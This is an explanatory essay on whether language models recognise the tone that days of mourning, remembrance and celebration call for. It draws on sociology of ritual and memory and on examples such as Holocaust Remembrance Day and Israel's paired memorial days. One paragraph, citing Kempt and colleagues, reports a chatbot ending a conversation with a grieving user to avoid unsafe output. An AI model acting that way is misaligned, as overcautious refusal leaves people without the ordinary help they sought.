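# Can Language Models Tell Days of Mourning and Remembrance from Days of Celebration?

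## What it means to recognise the tone an occasion calls for

Large language models are programs that produce text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. People ask them for short messages to mark a date, such as a greeting to customers, a notice to staff or a post for a school's page. Some dates call for good wishes and others for grief or solemn remembrance, and a cheerful message on a solemn date can wrong the people it concerns. Recognising the right tone depends partly on what a model knows about the date and partly on how it uses that knowledge.

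Suppose a shop asks a model for two messages to its customers, one for 1 January and one for 27 January. Almost any friendly message will do for New Year's Day, such as good wishes, thanks for last year's custom or a mention of the sale. But 27 January, the anniversary of the liberation of Auschwitz-Birkenau, is International Holocaust Remembrance Day. The UN General Assembly's *Holocaust Remembrance* (2005), a resolution that passed without a vote, set the date aside for a yearly commemoration of the victims. Columbia University's *Remembering the Victims of the Holocaust* describes the day as honouring six million Jewish victims and millions of other victims of Nazism. If the model keeps the New Year template and changes only the name of the day, the result will be an insult, even if it is fluent, courteous and free of factual error.

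### Moral register

The two messages differ in moral register, which is the tone and stance an occasion obliges people to take towards the people and events it concerns. A flat New Year greeting is a missed chance but breaks no obligation, whereas a jolly message on 27 January, Holocaust Remembrance Day, gives survivors and the families of the murdered a real grievance.

Linguists have used the term "register" since the 1950s for the way language varies with the situation. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) distinguishes it from style, which belongs to a person or a group. Shakespeare had a style, for example, whereas a weather forecast has a register no matter who reads it out. The linguist M. A. K. Halliday described situations by three variables. Field is what is going on and what the talk is about. Tenor is who takes part and how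 they relate to one another. Mode is the part that language plays, including whether people speak or write. *Field, Tenor And Mode* (2016), a blog post that quotes Halliday and Matthiessen's 2014 account, lists under tenor the participants' institutional roles, power, familiarity and feelings towards each other, and the values they attach to the subject, which may be neutral or loaded.

For the shop, mode is the same on both dates, a short written message. Tenor is mostly the same too, since a business is writing to people it barely knows. Field, or the subject matter, changes completely, and so do the values people attach to it. A model that has learned how shops write to customers therefore has most of the situation right but can still get the message badly wrong.

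Moral register goes beyond Halliday's notion of register. Halliday describes which language tends to occur in which situation, while moral register is a norm that a message can break even if many other shops send the same one. His concept of tenor also covers only the people taking part in the exchange. On 27 January, a shop owes the most consideration to the dead, who neither send nor read its message.

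Moral register is distinct from formality, but the two are easy to confuse, partly because much research on language models treats register as roughly the same thing as formality or type of text. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) measured formal register by counting features such as Latinate vocabulary, and found that models lean formal even when the prompt sets a neutral context. But a formal message can still have the wrong tone, as in "We are delighted to extend our compliments on the occasion of Holocaust Remembrance Day". An informal one, such as "Thinking of your gran today", may be exactly right between friends. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared models with human writers on 67 linguistic features across five registers, including academic writing and everyday speech, and found that the models' texts varied less than the human ones in four of the five. Such a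 comparison need not distinguish a eulogy from a wedding toast, though, since both are short speeches to a gathering.

Warmth towards the reader is also different from recognising the tone an occasion calls for. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) compares emails by people and by models, using a model to score each email from 1 to 7 for empathy and, separately, for formality. It defines empathy as acknowledging the recipient's perspective and trying to help with their concern. This is closer than formality to what a solemn day calls for, and a condolence letter should presumably score high on it. But a customer message for 27 January, International Holocaust Remembrance Day, could also score high by being very attentive to the customer, even if it said nothing fitting about the murdered.

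Sentiment, the positive or negative colouring of words, is the most tempting stand-in because software can measure it easily, but a low score proves little about whether a message suits a day of remembrance. *SONIC-O1* (2026), a test of models that take in audio and video, used a "Tone" score from 0 to 100, with higher values for warmer, more positive language. It notes that the right balance depends on context, and that a medical consultation may call for a serious tone and a good deal of emotional validation. On this measure, the shop's January greeting would probably score higher than its other message. But a grumble about the weather also scores low, and a good message for a remembrance day may thank those who keep the names of the dead alive, which raises the score.

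Kempt, Lavie and Nagel (2023), in *Appropriateness is all you need!*, distinguish social appropriateness, which follows the customs of a culture, from moral appropriateness, which covers what people owe each other in conversation. They write that rules of politeness rarely count as moral norms "except in extreme cases". They give the example of a user who tells a chatbot that they are grieving for their grandmother. If the chatbot ends the conversation to avoid unsafe output, it has produced nothing harmful in the usual sense, but people would call a human who did the same insensitive or rude.

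Moral register does not fit neatly on either side of that line. Which words, colours and gestures count as respectful depends on local custom, but Kempt and colleagues hold that moral norms do not vary with context. The most likely way to reconcile these is that the duty not to make light of the deaths is general, while custom determines what counts as making light of them. A model then needs both, because the general duty is of little use without knowledge of the custom.

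### Kinds of day

Three working categories help sort occasions, though scholars of ritual have much finer ones. A day of mourning is given to grief for the dead or for a disaster. A day of remembrance recalls a past event or its dead, in grief, gratitude, pride or a mixture. A festive day is one on which people expect joy and good wishes.

New Year's Day is festive and 27 January is a day of remembrance, but the categories overlap. The remembrance falls on the anniversary of a liberation, and people in many countries celebrate liberations with flags and music. A model that reasoned from the word "liberation" alone could mistake the day for a celebration. The day's official title, the United Nations' *International Day of Commemoration in memory of the victims of the Holocaust*, also begins with the same words as the International Day of Happiness, so a model has to infer the tone from the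 rest of the name or from knowledge of what happened.

### How a model comes by its tone

A language model gets its abilities in stages. In pretraining, developers train it on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The resulting model can continue text but is not yet much of an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong pretrained model. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Pretraining text surely contains many New Year greetings and memorial speeches, so a model has had ample opportunity to learn that they sound different. At this stage, it has learned how each kind of text continues.

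Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. Lambert divides it into three methods. Instruction tuning trains the model further on example questions with good answers, so that it responds instead of rambling. Preference tuning adjusts it towards answers people prefer. A newer method rewards the model for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Tone comes mainly from preference tuning, which Lambert describes as largely about style and about preferences that are hard to quantify. He contrasts two replies to someone panicking about a presentation the next day. One tells them to practise and stop overthinking. The other has the warm and engaging manner that preference tuning produces, and says that it sounds really stressful before offering a plan.

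The method needs a score for every answer, and asking a human each time would cost too much. Developers therefore train a preference model, also called a reward model, to stand in for the human. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, explains that people see two outputs at a time and say which is better, because their scores for single answers are inconsistent. Write x for the request, y for the answer people chose and y′ for the one they rejected. The preference model gives each answer a number, r(x, y) and r(x, y′), and in the usual form of the method it puts the probability that people choose y at

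P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))).

Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If two answers score 2 and 1, the formula gives the higher-scoring one about a 73 per cent chance of being chosen. If they score the same, each has a 50 per cent chance. The language model then writes many answers, the preference model scores them, and further training makes the language model more likely to write answers that score highly.

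Let x be the shop's request for 27 January, y a sober message and y′ a cheerful one. If people compared pairs like this during training, the preference model has direct evidence that they prefer the sober message. Otherwise, it scores the two messages based on what people preferred in other comparisons, and for most customer messages it is reasonable to prefer a friendly, upbeat draft. The formula has no separate term for respect for the dead, so this consideration affects the scores only through people's choices, and only if someone shows them a case in which it matters.

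*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives another picture of the stages, in which a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A pretrained model can presumably continue a text as a rabbi at a memorial or as a copywriter announcing a sale. The Assistant is another character, and post-training shapes its manners, as when Anthropic trains its model Claude to respond warmly and empathetically. If this picture is roughly right, a model may have learned how mourners speak, but the Assistant may still write like the copywriter when a shop asks for a message to customers.

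### Three senses of "recognise"

The question "Does the model recognise that 27 January is a solemn day?" can mean at least three things, and answering yes to one does not answer the others.

In the weakest sense, a model recognises the tone an occasion calls for if it can name that tone when asked. For example, when asked what tone suits a message for International Holocaust Remembrance Day, it answers that the message should be respectful and restrained, with no sales talk. The prompt includes the name of the day and the word "tone", and a model can answer correctly by repeating the kind of advice that is common on the internet.

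Recognition can also mean representing the difference internally. A model computes long lists of numbers as it processes text, and researchers can look for patterns in them that separate solemn from festive material before the model writes anything. Such a pattern would show that the distinction exists inside the model and not only in the answers it gives when asked, but it would not show that the model uses the distinction.

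The shop needs a model that acts on the difference without being asked. The owner types "write a short message to our customers for 27 January" and says nothing about tone, perhaps because they have not noticed what day it is. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave, uses the term "background desiderata" for implicit standards that a response should meet even though the user never states them and might not think of them if asked. For example, someone who wants code fixed probably does not want it back in another programming language. Likewise, the shop owner probably does not want a message that mocks the people murdered in the Holocaust, and would not expect to have to say so.

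A model could easily name the right tone for an occasion but fail to write in it. It might answer correctly when asked about the tone, then write about fresh starts and ten per cent off when asked for a shop's message to customers on that date in January, because nothing in the request prompts it to use what it knows. Chatbots are fairly good at responding with sympathy when the user's own words express feeling, but the shop's request expresses none.

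A model can also fail in the opposite way, by getting the tone right without recognising the occasion. Given the words "Holocaust Remembrance Day", it may write a sober message because "Holocaust" nearly always appears in sober text. The message would suit the shop's request, and the model would seem to be distinguishing mourning from celebration. Testing whether it recognises the occasion would require a prompt that gives only the date, or one that uses a day whose name reveals less about its tone.

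An assistant can take a day of remembrance into account without being asked and still write cheerfully when the occasion calls for it. For most shops, 27 January is also an ordinary working day, and a bakery that wants a birthday message for a customer born on that date should get a cheerful one. A request for a message "for 27 January" could refer to Holocaust Remembrance Day or just to the date. A good assistant might ask which the owner means, or mention the commemoration and let them decide.

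### What evidence exists

No published test appears to measure directly whether language models can tell solemn days from festive ones. The evidence comes from tests of related questions, and none of them applies fully to this one.

*CULEMO* (2025), the nearest test, asks models which emotions go with situations in six countries: the United Arab Emirates, the United States, Germany, Ethiopia, India and Mexico. The questions contain no explicit emotion words, so a model cannot copy the answer from the prompt, and 62 of them deal with cultural and religious practices. The test measures recognition in the sense of naming an emotion. Because every question is about emotion, it cannot show what a model does when nobody brings emotion up. A model could also know what people feel in a situation without knowing what a stranger with something to sell should write to them.

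Other studies look at the days themselves or at help with observing them. *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (2023) had an early OpenAI model list public holidays in different languages. Memorial Day appeared in the English list and Tomb-Sweeping Day in the Chinese one, both close to a New Year holiday. The exercise tested whether the holidays suited the culture of the language, and a list doesn't show whether the model would treat a day of mourning differently from a celebration. *CultureConverse* (2026) simulates longer conversations in which users from East and Southeast Asia want practical help, with scenarios that include religious festivals, funerals and memorials. This is much closer to real use, but the tasks mostly involve planning, such as guest lists, timing, ritual items, and relatives who follow different traditions. A model can handle all of these correctly but still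 use the wrong tone.

Research on the wording of messages comes closest to the shop's request. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) used a model to criticise greetings for faults that included a poor fit with the occasion, the recipient or the relationship between the two. This is very nearly the right criterion, but the instructions' example occasions are birthdays, holidays, promotions and recoveries, none of which involves a death.

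*High-Risk Memories?* (2026) audited how three older chatbots described Second World War atrocities in Ukraine. More than half of ChatGPT's answers to English and Russian prompts included moralising statements, but a smaller share of its answers in Ukrainian did. Bing Chat, which ran on a model of the same family, moralised in only 20 to 25 per cent of its answers. Because the chatbots were describing events and are several generations behind current ones, the figures are weak evidence of how a model today would word a message for a day of remembrance. But the same chatbot took a different stance towards the same dead depending on the language of the question, which is a reason to test in more than one language.

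## How scholars distinguish mourning, remembrance and celebration

For more than a century, sociologists and anthropologists have studied why people gather to mourn or celebrate, why others resent those who stay away, and how a group comes to remember events that none of its members saw. Their answers matter for judging a language model's messages because they explain how people can be obliged to adopt a certain tone on an occasion, whatever their mood.

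### Grief and commemoration in Durkheim

Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, described both joyful and sad rites in *The Elementary Forms of the Religious Life* (1912), which draws mainly on reports about Aboriginal Australians. Most of the rites are joyful, and people perform them confident that rain or plentiful game will follow. Durkheim notes that the rites' gravity "excludes neither animation nor joy". People hold the sad rites to meet a calamity, or to commemorate and lament one. He calls these rites piacular, from the Latin *piaculum*, which suggests expiation, but he uses the word for the response to any misfortune, bad omen or cause of fear.

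Mourning is his main example. He quotes Baldwin Spencer and Francis Gillen, two ethnographers who saw a man die among the Warramunga of central Australia. People ran to the camp wailing, threw themselves on the dying man's body and cut themselves with knives and pointed sticks. Custom determined who did what, even though the scene looked like a frenzy. The men who slashed their thighs were the dying man's maternal grandfather, his maternal uncle, and his wife's maternal uncle and brother. Other relatives had to cut off their hair, and the women had to keep silent throughout the mourning, which could last two years.

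Durkheim concludes that mourning is "a duty imposed by the group" and has fairly little to do with private sorrow. He notes that mourners who seem overcome often start chatting gaily as soon as someone mentions a practical matter, and that people punish those who mourn badly. For example, if a man doesn't cut himself as custom requires when his father-in-law dies, his wife's kin may take her away. The punishments are much stronger evidence because they show that other people regard mourning as an obligation. Bereaved people often laugh in the middle of real grief, so a sudden change of mood doesn't prove that their tears were insincere.

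According to a teaching edition of Durkheim's *Elementary Forms of Religious Life*, some of the ethnography he relied on was biased and flawed, and he never went to Australia. The details therefore deserve less trust than the general claim, which readers can check against funerals they have attended.

Durkheim explains the duty to mourn by the way a death shrinks a group, which leads the remaining members to draw together and press one another to feel what the situation calls for. A family that let one of its own die without tears would be admitting that nothing held it together. He extends this to events that nobody present lived through. Christians who fast in memory of the Passion, and Jews who fast on the anniversary of the fall of Jerusalem, consent to be sad in order to affirm their faith, rather than becoming sad spontaneously. Mourning doesn't require a death, either. Among the Arunta,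 another people of central Australia, a group wept and lamented for two weeks after thieves took its sacred objects.

Durkheim discusses remembrance in a separate chapter on representative or commemorative rites, in which people act out the past. He describes a series of Warramunga ceremonies in which performers follow the black snake, the mythical ancestor of a clan, from when he came out of the ground until he went back into it. Some scenes are epic and others are comic. In one, the ancestor's son has eaten a wallaby without sharing it, and his father tracks him down and makes him vomit it up. Spencer and Gillen also watched fifteen ceremonies, between 27 July and 23 August, in honour of a gigantic snake called the Wollunqua. The participants expected hardly any practical benefit. They held the ceremonies because their ancestors had, and came away with a sense of moral well-being. Durkheim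 took this as good evidence that commemoration affects people's minds by keeping a shared past alive and making them feel that they belong together.

One Warramunga clan had a laughing boy as its totem, the emblem and ancestor from which it took its name. The clan's four ceremonies were meant only to make people laugh, but they had the same standing as other ceremonies.

So in Durkheim's scheme, remembrance can be festive. People can commemorate an ancestor with jokes or the fall of a city with a fast. He contrasts rites with mere entertainment, writing that "when a rite serves only to distract, it is no longer a rite". A rite belongs to what he calls the serious life, because a group maintains itself through it. He treats this distinction as a matter of degree, since plain merry-making usually has some echo of serious life and a ceremony has some play, in different proportions.

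People stop work on sad feast days as well as joyful ones because, in his view, work belongs to ordinary life and any sacred day excludes it. The Catholic Mass serves for both weddings and burials. By his account, then, closed shops or a church service alone can't show whether a day is for mourning or celebration.

### Why people owe a feeling

In *L'expression obligatoire des sentiments* ("The Obligatory Expression of Feelings"), Marcel Mauss (1921) studied what people cried and sang at Australian funerals and found rules for almost everything. In south-eastern Queensland, a camp in mourning wailed for about ten minutes at sunrise and sunset, from the first burial of the body until the second. Legal kinship, much more than closeness in life, decided who took part. Where descent ran through the mother, a father and son hardly mourned each other, while relatives by marriage often had to show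 the most grief. Nearly all the mourners were women, especially the mothers, sisters and widow of the dead man. One observer reported that the Narrinyeri had to do a conventional amount of weeping and crying.

Durkheim wrote that the gestures of mourning generally have no connection with what the mourners feel. Mauss disagreed, or at least softened the claim. He thought convention and regularity left plenty of room for sincerity, as they do at European funerals, and that performing the rites together made the feelings more intense. This seems right. A widow who wears black because everyone expects it may also be heartbroken, and the custom gives her a way to show it.

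Mauss then says that the cries are signs, much like words and sentences, and that people have to utter them because the whole group understands them. Mourners make their feelings known to others, and through that to themselves, on others' behalf as well as their own. If he is right, silence also carries meaning, because a neighbour who says nothing after a death has left out something everyone expected to hear. The signs are also conventional. Mauss mentions that people in parts of Australia, Polynesia and the Americas used tears as a greeting, so weeping doesn't always signify grief.

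People can therefore judge a condolence letter drafted by a language model without settling whether the model feels anything. The family will read the letter as a sign from the person who sends it, and it can be right or wrong as a sign.

Arlie Hochschild, an American sociologist, applied the idea to everyday modern life. She opened her 1979 essay *Emotion Work, Feeling Rules, and Social Structure* by asking why people generally feel cheerful at parties, sad at funerals and happy at weddings. She answered that they work at it, guided by feeling rules, which are social norms about what one ought to feel or show in a situation. Her later book, *The Managed Heart*, describes these rules as defining what people owe to others. She calls it surface acting when a person adjusts only the outward display, and deep acting when the person tries to bring about the feeling itself. She compares all this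 to an exchange of gifts, in which people offer one another suitable feelings.

The 1979 essay adds that a feeling can be wrong in its direction, extent or duration. Most discussion of tactless messages is about direction, such as sending a cheerful message when sorrow was due. But a shop that told its customers it was "utterly devastated" on the anniversary of a distant earthquake would have the direction right and the extent wrong, and readers would probably find the message false or even self-important. A model that had learned only to write sadly about sad things would be prone to this mistake. The relatives by marriage whom Mauss describes fit the same pattern, since custom assigned each of them a role and an amount of mourning.

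Hochschild drew many of her illustrations from accounts by students at Berkeley, so the particular rules in them may be quite local. There is much stronger evidence that people have such rules at all, since Mauss and Durkheim found them in very different communities on another continent.

### How groups remember what nobody present saw

Unlike a funeral, a day of remembrance often brings together people who didn't know the dead, and Durkheim's work is less helpful for understanding these occasions. Olick and Robbins (1998), reviewing research on social memory, point out that he addressed memory directly only in his brief discussion of commemorative rituals, and only as a feature of societies he considered primitive.

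His follower Maurice Halbwachs took the subject much further in *The Social Frameworks of Memory* (1925) and in *The Collective Memory*, published after his death in Buchenwald in 1945. Halbwachs argued that people remember as members of groups. A family, a church or a nation supplies the dates, places and stories that its members use to locate their own experiences, and people who leave a group tend to lose the memories that went with it. Groups also let people "remember" events from before they were born. Halbwachs regarded his own knowledge of such national events as a borrowed memory from newspapers, books and other people's accounts. Groups rebuild the past to suit their present concerns, so a day's meaning can change while its date and name stay the same.

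If Halbwachs is right, a date has a tone only for a particular group, and the same date can have another tone, or none, for a neighboring group. A model that learns a single mood for each date is therefore too simple. Halbwachs's argument about commemoration requires only that individuals rely on others when they remember, so it isn't defeated by the usual objection that groups have no minds and can't literally remember.

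That leaves open how a group passes on a borrowed memory with the right feeling. In *What is a rite?*, D'Orsi and Dei (2018) count among Durkheim's most influential ideas his practical, performative view of rites, in which people create social bonds by doing things together. Paul Connerton built on that view in *How Societies Remember* (1989). He held that commemorative ceremonies differ from other rites because they refer openly to earlier persons and events and claim to re-enact them. They do this through the calendar, set words and gestures. People who stand in silence at eleven o'clock learn how to treat the dead by standing there, even if many of them couldn't name the battle. Connerton paid particular attention to the word "we" in such ceremonies, since people who keep saying it together come to feel that they form a community.

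On Connerton's account, much of what participants know is posture and habit, and few of them will ever have written it down. This makes it hard to learn the tone of a day from written sources alone. Set words, however, survive in print in great numbers, and a model should be able to reproduce them easily.

A solemn ceremony can also honor an unworthy cause. Every 9 November, the Nazi regime restaged its failed Munich putsch of 1923 where it had happened. In *Time Maps*, Zerubavel gives this as an example of how a ceremony gains force when people return to the same place on the same date.

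Rusu and Kantola (2016) describe celebrations as ritual means of patterning time. An annual cycle of holidays makes everyone revisit the same past at the same moment. Eviatar Zerubavel, who studies calendars, notes that American children learn about the Pilgrims from Thanksgiving long before they study them in history lessons. He examined the national calendars of 191 countries, nearly all that existed, and found that 139 (73 per cent) celebrate a national "birthday" that commemorates formal independence. Some, including Algeria and Eritrea, also mark the day the struggle for independence began. Six of Angola's seven national holidays for major historical events concerned its fight against Portugal between 1961 and 1975.

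These are proud days, but many of them are closely associated with a war and its dead, such as Armed Struggle Day and Heroes' Day on the Angolan list. The original event also does not determine how later generations will treat its anniversary. Cubans commemorate 26 July 1953, the date of a failed guerrilla attack, as the beginning of their revolution. Bangladesh's National Mourning Day, as Zerubavel calls it, goes back to a student demonstration on 21 February 1952 against making Urdu the official language of a province where most people spoke Bengali. He stresses that such episodes came to be seen as turning points only in hindsight.

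Zerubavel's count shows what governments want their citizens to remember, but not how people behave on the day, since a calendar entry is the same whether people spend the day at a cemetery or at the beach.

### Holidays that renew commitment and holidays that release tension

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought that Durkheim had treated all holidays as serving the same function. In *Toward a Theory of Public Ritual* (2000), Etzioni divided them into two types. Recommitment holidays, such as Easter and Passover, use stories and ceremonies to renew people's attachment to shared beliefs. Tension-management holidays, such as New Year's Eve, Mardi Gras and Purim, let people set aside some of the usual rules for a while. This supports the shared beliefs indirectly, by relieving the strain of living up to them. He expected these holidays to work best when they have a clear end, after which the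 usual rules return.

Real holidays don't fit this division so neatly, but it seems useful for someone writing a message, who would naturally be respectful for a recommitment holiday and playful for a holiday that releases tension.

New Year's Eve is harder to classify than its drink, noise and late hours suggest, because it also does something very close to what Etzioni says recommitment holidays do. *Democratic Temporal Rites*, a study of New Year's celebrations in the United States, found that the public announcement of midnight gave people a sense of collective belonging and hope. It describes radio listeners who heard church bells across the continent ring in 1926 and came to feel both the size of the nation and their connection to the rest of it.

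Purim is even harder to classify. Jews celebrate it with costumes, noise and often a lot of wine, which is why it counts as a release of tension. But they also read aloud the whole Book of Esther, the story of a plot to exterminate them, and Etzioni assigns the retelling of founding stories to recommitment. A writer who didn't know both the story and the customs might send a sombre message for Purim or miss why the day matters.

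Memorial Day, the American holiday for the military dead, should count as a holiday of recommitment. But a contributor to The Society Pages, a sociology site, writes that they usually treat it as the unofficial first day of summer and see a blockbuster film with friends. The contributor also takes up a call for research into why American holidays have moved from civic pride and remembrance towards family celebration. One blogger's habits prove little about the country, but they show that a holiday can serve one purpose for a bereaved family and another for people who spend it at the cinema.

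Some commemorations never take hold. Schwartz (2008), in *Collective Memory and Abortive Commemoration*, calls Presidents' Day an "abortive commemoration". He treats commemorative days as a way to spread ideals and moral judgements through a society, and he allows that they can help maintain power and control as well as affirm values that elites and ordinary people share. Etzioni and Durkheim write mainly about how ritual holds people together, but the political sociologist Steven Lukes argued in the 1970s that political rituals may also deepen a society's divisions. A parade that renews one community's commitment can humiliate another, which is part of the trouble with days whose meaning people dispute.

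The division is also hard to use as a guide to tone, because it sorts holidays by what they do for a society, and grief and joy can do the same thing. The Fourth of July and International Holocaust Remembrance Day both renew commitment to shared values, but Americans wish each other a happy Fourth, and a similar greeting would be inappropriate on Holocaust Remembrance Day. A writer who knows that a day is a recommitment holiday knows that it has a serious purpose, but still has to find out whether congratulations are welcome.

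### Who owes remembrance to whom

The sociologists explain how groups come to expect certain feelings, but say less about whether outsiders must meet those expectations. The philosopher Avishai Margalit takes up that question in *The Ethics of Memory* (2002). He begins with an Israeli officer who could not recall the name of a soldier killed under his command. When this came out, people were angry because they felt the officer had failed to care about the soldier, even though forgetting the name did the dead man no further harm.

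Margalit distinguishes thick relations, which rest on a shared past, from thin relations between people who have only their humanity in common. Parents and children, friends, lovers and fellow countrymen have thick relations. In his terms, ethics governs thick relations and morality governs thin ones. He places remembering almost entirely within ethics, because it is part of caring and nobody can care about everyone. A Norwegian therefore has no general duty to remember the dead of a Peruvian earthquake, though a Peruvian may well have one.

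He makes an exception for radical evil. Humanity as a whole should remember crimes such as enslavement and mass extermination, because they attack the basis of morality. The exception covers 27 January, so even a shop in a country with no connection to the Holocaust can't treat the day as irrelevant to it.

Margalit doesn't think people should devote themselves entirely to remembrance. He recalls his parents disagreeing about this after the war. His mother thought the surviving Jews should form communities of memory, like candles lit for the dead. His father answered that they were people, not candles, and should think mainly about the future.

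Margalit's account is least convincing when the tie between two groups is a wrong that one did to the other. If the grandparents of a town's residents deported their Jewish neighbours, the residents surely have a stronger duty to remember those neighbours than people elsewhere do. That duty comes from what their grandparents did and has little to do with closeness or care. Margalit could reply that the residents inherit the duty through thick relations with their grandparents, but it would still be a duty to people outside those relations.

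When wording messages, it helps to distinguish the duty to remember from the duty not to insult, which applies to many more people. A bakery in Oslo need not mention the anniversary of a foreign disaster, but it must not joke about it if it does mention it or writes to customers from the affected country. A language model writes both for people who have a duty to remember and for people who don't, often without knowing which kind of user it has. An apology for a country's past crimes is fitting from its head of state but absurd from a florist in another country, even if the wording is identical.

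### Why sentiment does not settle the tone

None of these scholars would expect a sentiment score to distinguish a solemn occasion from a light one, though they disagree on many other points.

Mauss found hardly anything elegiac in the funeral songs he collected. Some consisted only of a question and a statement, such as asking where the singer's nephew was or saying that her husband was dead. Many were crude insults and curses against the sorcerers blamed for the death. Software that scored their sentiment would probably find anger or a flat recital of facts, with little sorrow, even though the songs were what the occasion required.

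Positive feeling can be just as solemn. On Malta's Victory Day, people remember the end of a four-month Ottoman siege in 1565, and a speaker may express pride in the defenders and gratitude that the island was saved without saying anything sad. The speech would score as positive in sentiment but be quite unlike a birthday greeting. Durkheim likewise described cheerful rites that remained solemn while people danced.

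Grief, pride and gratitude can all be solemn because solemnity concerns how seriously people take the object of their feeling. Durkheim traced that seriousness to the bonds of the group, and Margalit to care for particular people. On either view, a mourner and a proud veteran can both be solemn while feeling opposite things. Psychologists' two usual scales for emotion, valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how intense it is), don't measure solemnity, since quiet gratitude at a war grave and quiet contentment after lunch could score about the same on both.

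The sentence "We are grateful to everyone who stood by us in difficult times" could appear on a café's loyalty card after a slow winter or in a mayor's speech to the last survivors of a siege. The words are equally positive in both places, but adding the offer of a free muffin as thanks would please the café's customers and offend the survivors.

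## Days that mix grief and joy, and days whose meaning is disputed

Israel mourns its war dead until sunset and then begins celebrating its independence. Few Israelis dispute when to mourn and when to celebrate. Other days mix grief and joy at the same time, and on a few of them people disagree about whether to congratulate one another at all.

### From mourning to a party in one evening

Remembrance Day, on which Israel mourns fallen soldiers and victims of terrorism, is immediately followed by Independence Day. Days in the Hebrew calendar begin at sunset, so the expected tone changes in the early evening while the civil date stays the same. In 2026 the change fell on Tuesday 21 April. Newsday (2026) described radio stations dropping their sad songs after sundown, and a celebration with trumpets and drums on Mount Herzl, where families had been visiting the military cemetery. An Independence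 Day greeting sent by a New York company at ten that morning would have reached its Israeli customers at five in the afternoon, while the country was still in mourning.

The anthropologist Don Handelman and the sociologist Elihu Katz studied the state ceremonies that open Israel's Remembrance Day and Independence Day, and argued that they have to be understood together. Remembrance Day opens at the Western Wall in Jerusalem at eight in the evening, according to the Ministry of Defense's *Memorial Day*, and the president and the army's chief of staff attend the lighting of a memorial candle. Sirens stop traffic that evening and again the next morning. They hold a single note, unlike the rising and falling siren that warns of an attack. Handelman and Katz found some of the same steadiness and stillness in the ceremony.

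The ceremony on Mount Herzl the following evening begins by closing Remembrance Day. Soldiers raise the flag from half-mast, and then the state honours selected citizens by having them light torches. JPPI's *What Does the Cancellation of the Torch Lighting Ceremony Really Mean?*, a commentary from an Israeli policy institute, summarises Katz and Handelman's view that the torches display values, such as patriotism and public service, that Israelis share despite their political differences. Durkheim thought rites served a similar purpose.

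There are two accounts of why the days fall next to each other. Young, in *When a Day Remembers*, stresses ideology. By putting the soldiers' deaths next to the birth of the state, the government turned an old religious pattern of destruction and redemption into a national one, with the celebration relieving the mourning. My Jewish Learning gives chance a larger role. Early Independence Days included tributes to the dead, which some bereaved families felt the festivities overshadowed. In 1950 Independence Day fell on the Sabbath, when mourning would have been inappropriate, so the memorials took place separately. David Ben-Gurion, the prime minister, then insisted on keeping the days side by side. The accounts are compatible, since Ben-Gurion could have had ideological reasons for keeping an arrangement that began by chance.

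Some bereaved families have never accepted that Israel's Remembrance Day falls right before Independence Day. The Forward's *Bereaved Want Space Between Memorial and Independence Days* reported on a 2010 campaign by Yosef Tamir, whose brother died in action in 1971. About 3,000 people had signed his petition to move Remembrance Day or at least put a day in between. Tamir said he could not enjoy Independence Day just after returning from the cemetery. He also thought the arrangement was bad for the dead, because people spent the day of mourning preparing for the party. Ron Kehrmann, whose daughter died in an attack on a Haifa bus in 2003, opposed the campaign. He thought the days belonged together because independence had required the loss of lives like hers. Because bereaved families disagree, a writer can't settle the question just by asking them.

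The Algemeiner's *Memorial to Independence Day* (2023) quotes a Dr Larrar, who distinguishes a person's mourning, which usually lasts months or a year, from a nation's, which is symbolic. He says nobody can be in deep and sincere mourning and celebrate the same evening. This explains why most of the country can switch from mourning to celebration, and why the switch is so hard for people who are grieving in the ordinary sense. In My Jewish Learning's *A Memorial Day to Remember* (2016), a visitor recalls a subdued Independence Day with young guides whose army service was too recent for them to celebrate.

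Other people have tried to soften the change. Ritualwell's *Havdalah* describes a ceremony that the Israeli congregation Beit Tefilah Israeli created for the hour between the two days. The ceremony borrows from the prayer that separates the Sabbath from the working week and includes the novelist David Grossman's eulogy for his son, who was killed in combat in 2006.

Radio stations make the change through their choice of music. The Society for Cultural Anthropology's *The Songs of the Siren* describes Danny Kaplan's interviews with Israeli music programmers, whose choices he found strikingly uniform. They chose a genre called homeland songs for days of commemoration and made a similar shift after serious terrorist attacks. A professional can therefore learn the public tone of a day quite reliably, at least when colleagues agree on it.

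But not everyone in the country shares the public mood. My Jewish Learning notes that ultra-Orthodox Jews who reject Zionism ignore both days, and that pictures of them going about their business during the siren cause anger every year. On 15 May, Palestinians commemorate the *nakba*, or catastrophe, in which hundreds of thousands of them fled or lost their homes in the war around Israel's creation. Many of them would find a message congratulating "everyone" on independence offensive at any hour.

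### Joking with the dead

On the Mexican Day of the Dead, people grieve and celebrate at the same time. Families prepare for the dead to visit on 1 and 2 November, often expecting dead children on the first day and adults on the second. They clean graves and build altars with marigolds, candles, photographs and whatever the dead person liked to eat or drink. Sugar skulls carry the names of living people. Friends write and newspapers publish *calaveras*, comic verses that imagine the death of a living person, such as a colleague or a politician.

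A solemn condolence message would miss much of what the Day of the Dead involves, and so would one that treated it as a Mexican Halloween, because families are honouring relatives who have died. The right tone also depends on how recent the death was. A joke that suits a great-grandfather's altar could be cruel at the altar of a child who died a few months earlier. In Huaquechula, in the state of Puebla, families build tall white altars for relatives who died during the past year and open their homes to visitors.

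In *Is There a Mexican View of Death?* (2003), the anthropologist Stanley Brandes questioned the popular idea that Mexicans are unusually relaxed about dying. He argued that the jokes and sweets belong to a particular festival, and that Mexicans grieve at funerals much as other people do. A writer who had learned that "Mexicans laugh at death" would risk offending a Mexican family that had just lost someone.

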